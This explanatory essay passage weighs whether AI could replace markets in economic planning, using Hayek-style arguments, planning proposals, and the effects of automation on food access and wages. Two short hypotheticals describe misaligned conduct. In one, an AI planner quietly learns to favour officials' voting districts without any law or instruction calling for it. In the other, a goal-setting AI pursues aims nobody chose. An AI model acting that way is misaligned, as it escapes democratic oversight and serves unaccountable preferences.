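In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu supposed that AI could do all the calculating and data gathering that markets do, which he called "a very big if." He still rejected AI socialism, because it would concentrate power and because markets create information as well as process it. He also applied Hayek's argument to the AI industry, writing that Google and Microsoft were already centralizing information and that a large share of humanity might end up getting its information from the same model. He therefore wanted governments to regulate AI to keep knowledge and power dispersed.

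Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University, would centralize large investments and leave most other decisions to markets. In The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, he describes an economy with two digital currencies. People would spend credits on consumption, and companies would pay for supplies in points. A company could not turn leftover points into anyone's income or save them to expand. For a big project, it would apply to its sector's Investment Board, which would include elected representatives of workers and consumers.

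Benanav gives the example of an AI application for a school district that costs 20 to 30 million points, when the education board has 100 million to spend that year. Teachers could try existing AI tools without asking anyone, but the board would have to weigh the new application against everything else that schools need. A public database called the Data Matrix would help forecast the effects of each choice but would not make the decision. *Beyond capitalism* (Benanav, 2026) proposes introducing the system through a series of reforms while markets keep running.

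The technology critic Evgeny Morozov thinks even this gives committees too much power. In The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, he argues that people discover what AI is for by using it, and that their wants change as they do, so no board can settle the right criteria beforehand. He prefers many local projects, such as a city's own model for its schools, clinics and housing offices, under rules that residents set. Benanav answered that large projects all need computing power, electricity and specialists, so somebody must choose among the projects. Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, called the old quarrels over allocation "period pieces," but computer chips are still scarce.

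Only Sandbu's version depends on AI replacing prices, so most of the economic objections apply to it far more than to the others.

### Wants without trade-offs

Pirrong grants that software might use his income, address and past purchases to guess which car he would buy. He doubts that it could learn how much leisure he would give up to buy more things, since that is private and can change from day to day.

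Suppose a planner has enough fish for 50 households and asks 100 whether they want some. Ninety may say yes, but their answers don't show which 50 want it most, because a household gives up nothing by saying yes. If each household instead has 10 tokens for the week's food, the planner can raise the price of fish until only 50 buy it. Those are the households that would rather have fish than the other food they could buy with those tokens.

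More capable AI reduces this problem. A model trained on millions of people's purchases might pick most of the right 50 households without any tokens. But it would have learned from the trade-offs people made when spending limited money. Once its predictions decided who got fish, people could also gain by acting as if they liked fish more than they did, just as phone users in Kenya changed their habits when a payment formula rewarded them for it.

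Token budgets are the planner's best answer. Feeding America's shares make food banks face real trade-offs, and Benanav's credits would do the same for shoppers. A planner could also use credits to measure the value of leisure. If ten people must work on Sunday and only four volunteer for 20 credits, the planner can raise the offer until ten do. This deals with Pirrong's example without requiring private ownership of factories, but it gives up Sandbu's hope of going beyond prices because the credit offers act as prices.

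AI agents could make such budgets easier to use. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car to get to work. A planner might know her bank balance and her commute, but not that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount. An agent working for Sarah could learn this by asking her, just as Anthropic's agents interviewed employees before trading for them. Martinelli sets a higher standard, requiring a planner to give each person the exact car they would have chosen in a free market, but few car dealers could meet that standard either.

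According to Cosmos Institute, Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute propose competing AI intermediaries that would pool many consumers, judge how much good a product did them, and pay suppliers for that instead of for hours or subscriptions. Cosmos Institute objects that each intermediary would need its own definition of what is good for people, and that most users would never examine that definition. An agent that only spends a fixed budget on its owner's instructions avoids much of this problem, because the owner can see what it bought.

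### When the market data stops

Sandbu suggests that AI could collect prices from vast numbers of transactions and infer what people want and what things cost to make. Pirrong's best objection is that if AI allocates everything, those transactions never happen. A smarter model would not solve this problem, because the price data would not exist.

The planner would still have records, but they would mostly show its own decisions. Suppose it sends a town 60 loads of rice and 40 of potatoes each year because the town bought those amounts in the last year of the market. Five years later, the town would prefer the reverse. The records would still show 60 loads of rice delivered and eaten, because people had no alternative, and a model retrained on them would predict the old ratio with more confidence.

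One remedy is to keep a small market running to measure demand. In a country of 10 million households, the planner could give 100,000 randomly chosen households tokens to spend at prices that balance supply and demand. That sample would show the national share of households preferring potatoes to within about 0.3 percentage points. But a town of 5,000 households would have only about 50 in the sample, and the margin of error there would be about 14 points. Hayek thought a central planner would miss such local differences. The planner could improve the local figures by giving tokens to more people, but doing this widely enough would recreate a market for consumer goods.

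Prices for fuel and machines are harder to get this way, because the producers are the ones who know the costs. Electricity auctions show a possible solution. Pirrong describes how regional operators in the United States run central auctions in which power companies offer to supply electricity and customers bid for it, for each location and hour, and sometimes for every five minutes. Software then calculates which plants should run. He compares this with Lange and Lerner's planned economy. The central calculation is enormous, and better software would improve it, but it depends on figures from companies that lose money if they offer power below cost. A company with the only spare plant can still ask for far more than its costs, so the operators need rules against that.

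Ova argues that a planner that replaces prices fails if it cannot compute the plan or cannot get truthful reports, and that better algorithms help only with the first problem. Gmeiner and Harper expect lying to increase as the plan covers more of the economy, because feeding the planner false information would become the main way left to get ahead. They compare it to drivers who put a mannequin in the passenger seat to use a carpool lane. AI should be good at catching lies of that sort, for instance by comparing a factory's reported output with its electricity use, but hidden capacity, which was the Soviet planners' problem, would be harder to catch.

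Ova's claim covers only economies that abolish prices, so it is compatible with market socialism with public ownership, like Lange's. Ova says an economy without market prices would count against the claim if it lasted a century without collapsing or bringing them back, though nobody now alive is likely to see the result of this test. The Soviet Union lasted 62 years from 1929.

### Products nobody has asked for

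Sony launched the Walkman, a portable cassette player, in 1979. Its surveys had suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach. Cosmos Institute concludes that better surveys could not have led Sony to the product, partly because people came to want it only once it existed. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply to Sandbu from a Dutch pension manager, makes the same argument about the iPhone, which consumers were not asking for in 2006.

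The sociologist Olessia Kirtchik objects more broadly to planning by prediction. INDEP's *Article By Olessia Kirtchik On Algorithmic Prediction And Economic Planning* (2026) summarizes her argument that AI projects the past forward without looking for underlying mechanisms. She asks whether a model built on earlier market data could have predicted the 2008 financial crisis. Most investors with their own money at stake did not predict it either, so the crisis is poor evidence that markets would do better than a model.

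AI systems can also go beyond what they have seen, and they now solve mathematical problems that defeated researchers for decades. But a computer can't check a new product the way it checks a proof, because the product has to be made and offered to people before anyone knows whether they want it. AI could design thousands of candidates, and a planner could sell small batches for tokens in randomly chosen towns. This is a good answer to the claim that planners cannot innovate at all. The important question then becomes APG's, about who decides which ideas to test and which failures deserve a second chance.

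Suppose there are 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good. One planner reviews them all, approving half of the good ones and a fifth of the bad ones, so it runs 230 trials and finds 50 good products. If five independent funders with the same skill review the same ideas and test any that at least one of them approves, they run about 702 trials and find 97 good products. Finding the extra 47 products takes 472 more trials, which is worthwhile if a good product is worth more than about ten trials.

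Markets work more like the five funders and are wasteful in the same way. Gmeiner and Harper cite estimates that about 40% of new consumer products fail, and that only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 survived five years. They think markets do better than planners because unprofitable businesses close quickly. A planned economy could copy this by giving several agencies separate budgets and closing the ones that choose badly. Using five copies of one AI model would not work, because they would tend to approve and miss the same ideas.

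### Knowing about an opportunity and acting on it

The economist Israel Kirzner told a story about a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy to calm her teething child. The toy is a clear plastic container with marbles in it. She had marbles at home and could have made it for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but did not act on them. Cosmos Institute takes the story to show that a planner with every fact in the economy would still lack an entrepreneur's alertness.

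The story is a weak case against AI. The mother was tired and not thinking about containers, while software can search millions of combinations of household objects without getting tired. Cosmos Institute's example of a bank manager is stronger. During a meeting, she senses that a business owner asking for more time on a loan is hiding something, but she could not list the cues she noticed, such as his posture and the rhythm of his speech.

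AI may be able to learn that kind of tacit knowledge too. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory cannot teach, and computers have now learned to drive cars by practice instead of from a textbook. A model trained on enough recordings of loan meetings, with the outcomes, might learn to spot the same signs. Cosmos Institute replies that driving is mostly about seeing and moving, that somebody has to choose what to record, and that the manager pays attention partly because her own reputation is at risk. The last point applies however capable the model is. If an AI planner makes a bad loan, it loses nothing and the borrowers and taxpayers pay, so whoever runs the planner would need to have something at stake.

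The AI company Thinking Machines has sided with Hayek, arguing that planning fails because productive knowledge is local, short-lived and belongs to the people who acquired it at work, not "because of insufficient intelligence." Its argument appeared in a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, which the economics blog Cafe Hayek quotes.

Martinelli argues that no AI could take the entrepreneur's place. He distinguishes three kinds of agent. An active agent, such as a thermostat, responds to its surroundings. A reactive agent can also work out how to reach a goal that someone gives it, and a proactive agent can set new goals of its own. He thinks only individual entrepreneurs, not AI or government agencies, can be proactive in the way a market needs. He means this to hold however good AI becomes, which is a bold claim given that AI agents already run small shops and choose what to stock.

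Even if he is wrong about what AI can do, his distinction raises a problem for planners. An AI system that only pursues the goals it receives would miss the Walkman. One that sets its own goals might find it but might also pursue things that nobody chose, so a planner would face the alignment problem at the scale of a whole economy. Entrepreneurs set their own goals too, but each controls only a little capital and can use it only as long as customers or investors agree.

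An AI planner could leave room for human entrepreneurs. Gmeiner and Harper worry that the planner would treat entrepreneurs as errors, because a system that enforces a plan looks for deviations and corrects them. It might expand a deviation that proved useful, but it would still treat the next newcomer as an error. China got around this problem by letting companies sell on the open market once they had met the state's targets. A planner could also exempt small companies, but they would come under its control as they grew, which could discourage their owners from expanding.

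### Who chooses the objective

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe AI as a "social technology" that, like a market or a bureaucracy, reorganizes relations among people. They do not expect it to produce a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, an AI planner would still have staff who chose its data, wrote its objective and decided when to overrule it.

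Gmeiner and Harper think that power would pass from elected officials to the programmers of an AI planner. If a parliament voted to reduce health spending, the planner could comply by no longer treating the chronically ill, so somebody would have to write exceptions. For example, a cancer drug might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and give a dying patient two or three more months. The planner would buy the drug under a rule to preserve life, but under a rule to get the most health for the money, it would treat other patients instead. Programmers would write thousands of such rules, and elected officials would be blamed for them while relying on the programmers to explain them.

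Gmeiner and Harper expect an AI planner to notice how officials adjust its recommendations and to adapt to what they "really want." If officials kept moving deliveries toward districts that had voted for them, the system could learn to favor those districts in advance, and this preference would not appear in any law or instruction.

Benanav responds by keeping the choice of objective openly political. Rival factions on his boards would argue for different projects, and citizens could petition to change the indicators in the Data Matrix. Morozov replies that values chosen by a distant committee lose their legitimacy by the time they reach the people who live with them. He is right that people may feel no attachment to a board's decision, but most people also feel little attachment to a company's investment plan, which they cannot vote on.

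Elections alone would not be enough, because people also need to be able to contest decisions in their own cases. Bismillah Bee in Telangana could vote, but she still waited more than seven years for grain because of a false record. The British patients who warned about the five-year limit in the liver formula could see that the rule was unfair, but nobody was obliged to answer them.

Being able to leave also matters, and the only way out of a national plan may be to emigrate. Tokens offer a limited way out because people can spend them on something else. Competing public suppliers would provide another. Sandbu's planner, which predicts what each person needs and sends it, would offer neither unless people could refuse a delivery and take something of equal value instead.

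### Fewer people in charge

Acemoglu uses the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which killed about five million people, to show the harm a planner can do with good information. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so a better computer would have helped him take more.

Roger Myerson, whose theorem with Mark Satterthwaite limits what any bargaining scheme can achieve, worries in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI will make concentrated power easier to hold. He divides workers by whether they could work from home during the COVID-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could, because they processed information for large organizations, while "caretakers" had to be physically present. The machines of the 19th century replaced muscles and made it easier to send information over long distances,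 so the 20th century needed many more networkers. Myerson thinks this educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can learn the networkers' jobs from records of their work, so fewer people could direct larger organizations.

The more people an order passes through, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or expose it. Suppose that an order to take grain from a hungry district passes through 300 officials, each with a 1% chance of refusing or telling a newspaper. If they decide independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one does. If software carries out the order and only 20 people know about it, the chance is 18%. But fear can keep all 300 silent, as it kept most officials silent in China in 1959, and officials with discretion can steal, as some Indian shopkeepers did with grain. A government could replace part of the lost check by publishing every order the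 software carries out, but only if the people giving the orders could not stop publication.

Power can also concentrate without a socialist planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig fear this could happen if AI favors larger companies. APG describes a scenario in which a single AI company controls much of a country's production and information and works closely with its government. Such an economy would be close to central planning even though nobody had voted for it.

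In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued about a related question, whether people should hand decision-making power to AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand that power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about leaving life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

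Allocation falls partly on each side of Amodei's line. A self-driving car performs a task, because the passenger chooses the destination. Software that ranks patients for a liver also performs a task when it sorts the list, but choosing how many years of life to count is an act of governing. Counting five years instead of 15 moved livers from younger patients to older ones. An AI system could sort the list under a rule that people had chosen and could change. If it also chose the number of years, it would be settling a dispute between two groups of citizens.

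### Food after wages

Farm laborers in Bengal could no longer afford rice in 1943 because its price rose much faster than their wages. Automation could have a similar effect even as food gets cheaper, because wages could fall even faster. Suppose a worker earns 100 a week and food costs 5 a kilo, so a week's wage buys 20 kilos. If machines cut the price of food to 1 a kilo but also take over the worker's job, and the best wage on offer falls to 10, a week's wage buys only 10 kilos.

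Nobody knows whether wages will fall like this, but Myerson points out that economic theory allows it if the owners of companies and capital take a larger share of income. Economists have usually argued that the winners from new technology gain more than the losers lose. Myerson finds this argument less persuasive when the winners may never compensate the losers.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy in which machines make one good very cheaply, while another, such as land, stays fixed. A third good stands for everything else and also serves as money. Total rent on the land is then:

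land rent = (β/γ) × (M − spending on the machine-made good)

M is the total amount of the third good, and β and γ measure how much people care about land and about the third good. If β and γ are equal, M is 100, and people spend 40 on the machine-made good, land rent is 60. Suppose the machine-made good then falls to a quarter of its original price. If people buy twice as much of it, they spend 20 on it and rent rises to 80. If they buy four times as much, rent stays at 60, and if they buy six times as much, rent falls to 40. Cheaper food can therefore raise rent, lower it or leave it unchanged, although people often assume that it always makes housing expensive.

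Song finds that when β and γ are equal, the share of land a person uses is the average of their share of everyone's remaining purchasing power and their share of land ownership. In a village of 100 people with equal purchasing power, where ten people own all the land, each owner uses 5.5% of it and everyone else uses 0.5%. If automation then removes the income of the 90 who own nothing, their share falls to zero. They also cannot buy food, even at a price close to nothing, so in Sen's terms they have entered the starvation set, although the economy could easily feed them.

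Under Sen's list of entitlements, people who can't sell their labor can still receive transfers, such as a planner's grant of goods or a cash income, or own something that pays, such as a share of capital. Song finds that cash is at least as good for the recipient as a grant of goods that costs the same, because it can buy the same goods or others. But the grant is the cheapest way to guarantee everyone a minimum amount of a particular good.

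Giving people goods, cash or a share of capital also has different effects when conditions change unexpectedly. For example, a household that needs 10 a week for food and 10 for a room could receive the food and room themselves, 20 in cash, or a share of capital that pays 10 from land and 10 from machines.

| What changes | Grant of food and a room | Cash income | Share of land and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
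| Nothing | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Rents double | Everything | 20 of the 30 needed | Everything, as the land now pays 20 |
| Food price doubles | Everything, if the planner has the food | 20 of the 30 needed | 20 of the 30 needed |
| The household needs medicine costing 10 instead of the room | Food but no medicine | Everything | Everything |
| Machines pay half as much | Everything | Everything | 15 of the 20 needed |
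| The government stops the program | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

The grant protects the household best against rising prices, but it fails when the household's needs change and the planner doesn't notice. Cash payments could rise automatically with prices, but somebody would have to keep the formula up to date, which did not happen with Maharashtra's income limit. In a food shortage, more cash would mostly raise food prices.

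A share of capital is the only one of the three that lasts after the program ends, but it is risky because its value depends on the kind of capital. In one of Song's simulations, the income from owning computing capacity falls almost to zero as technology improves, because each machine does more and capacity stops being scarce. In another, where capacity still limits output, that income rises from about 446 to 607. If a government gave everyone shares in data centers, those shares could therefore be worth a lot or very little.

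Dividing one asset equally can also make access less equal. If retired farmers own land but have little income, and nurses have an income but no land, the two groups have roughly equal access. Taking the farmers' land and sharing it among everyone would leave the farmers with less access than the nurses. Song simulates an extreme case in which equal land ownership raises the Gini coefficient of access from 0, where everyone has the same access, to about 0.12.

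None of the three requires a planner that decides what everyone gets. Ova reports that in 2019 the United States, the United Kingdom and Finland had almost the same inequality in market income, with Gini coefficients of 0.505, 0.508 and 0.512. After taxes and transfers, the coefficients were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. Ova warns that the similarity in market income partly reflects differences in pensions and employment, but the figures after taxes and transfers show how much a market economy can redistribute when its voters want it to.

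Whether people would keep these claims after automation is a political question. Workers can strike, and governments need their taxes. People whose work nobody needed would have only their votes and legal rights to protect their income. Funding for SNAP, the US food program, lapsed in November 2025, when most adults still had jobs. Ownership is harder to interrupt than a payment, but it also depends on courts to enforce it. A household that sells its shares in a bad month no longer has them the next year. A public fund that no one can sell would prevent such sales, but it would give people little more security than a cash program if the government could cut its payments.
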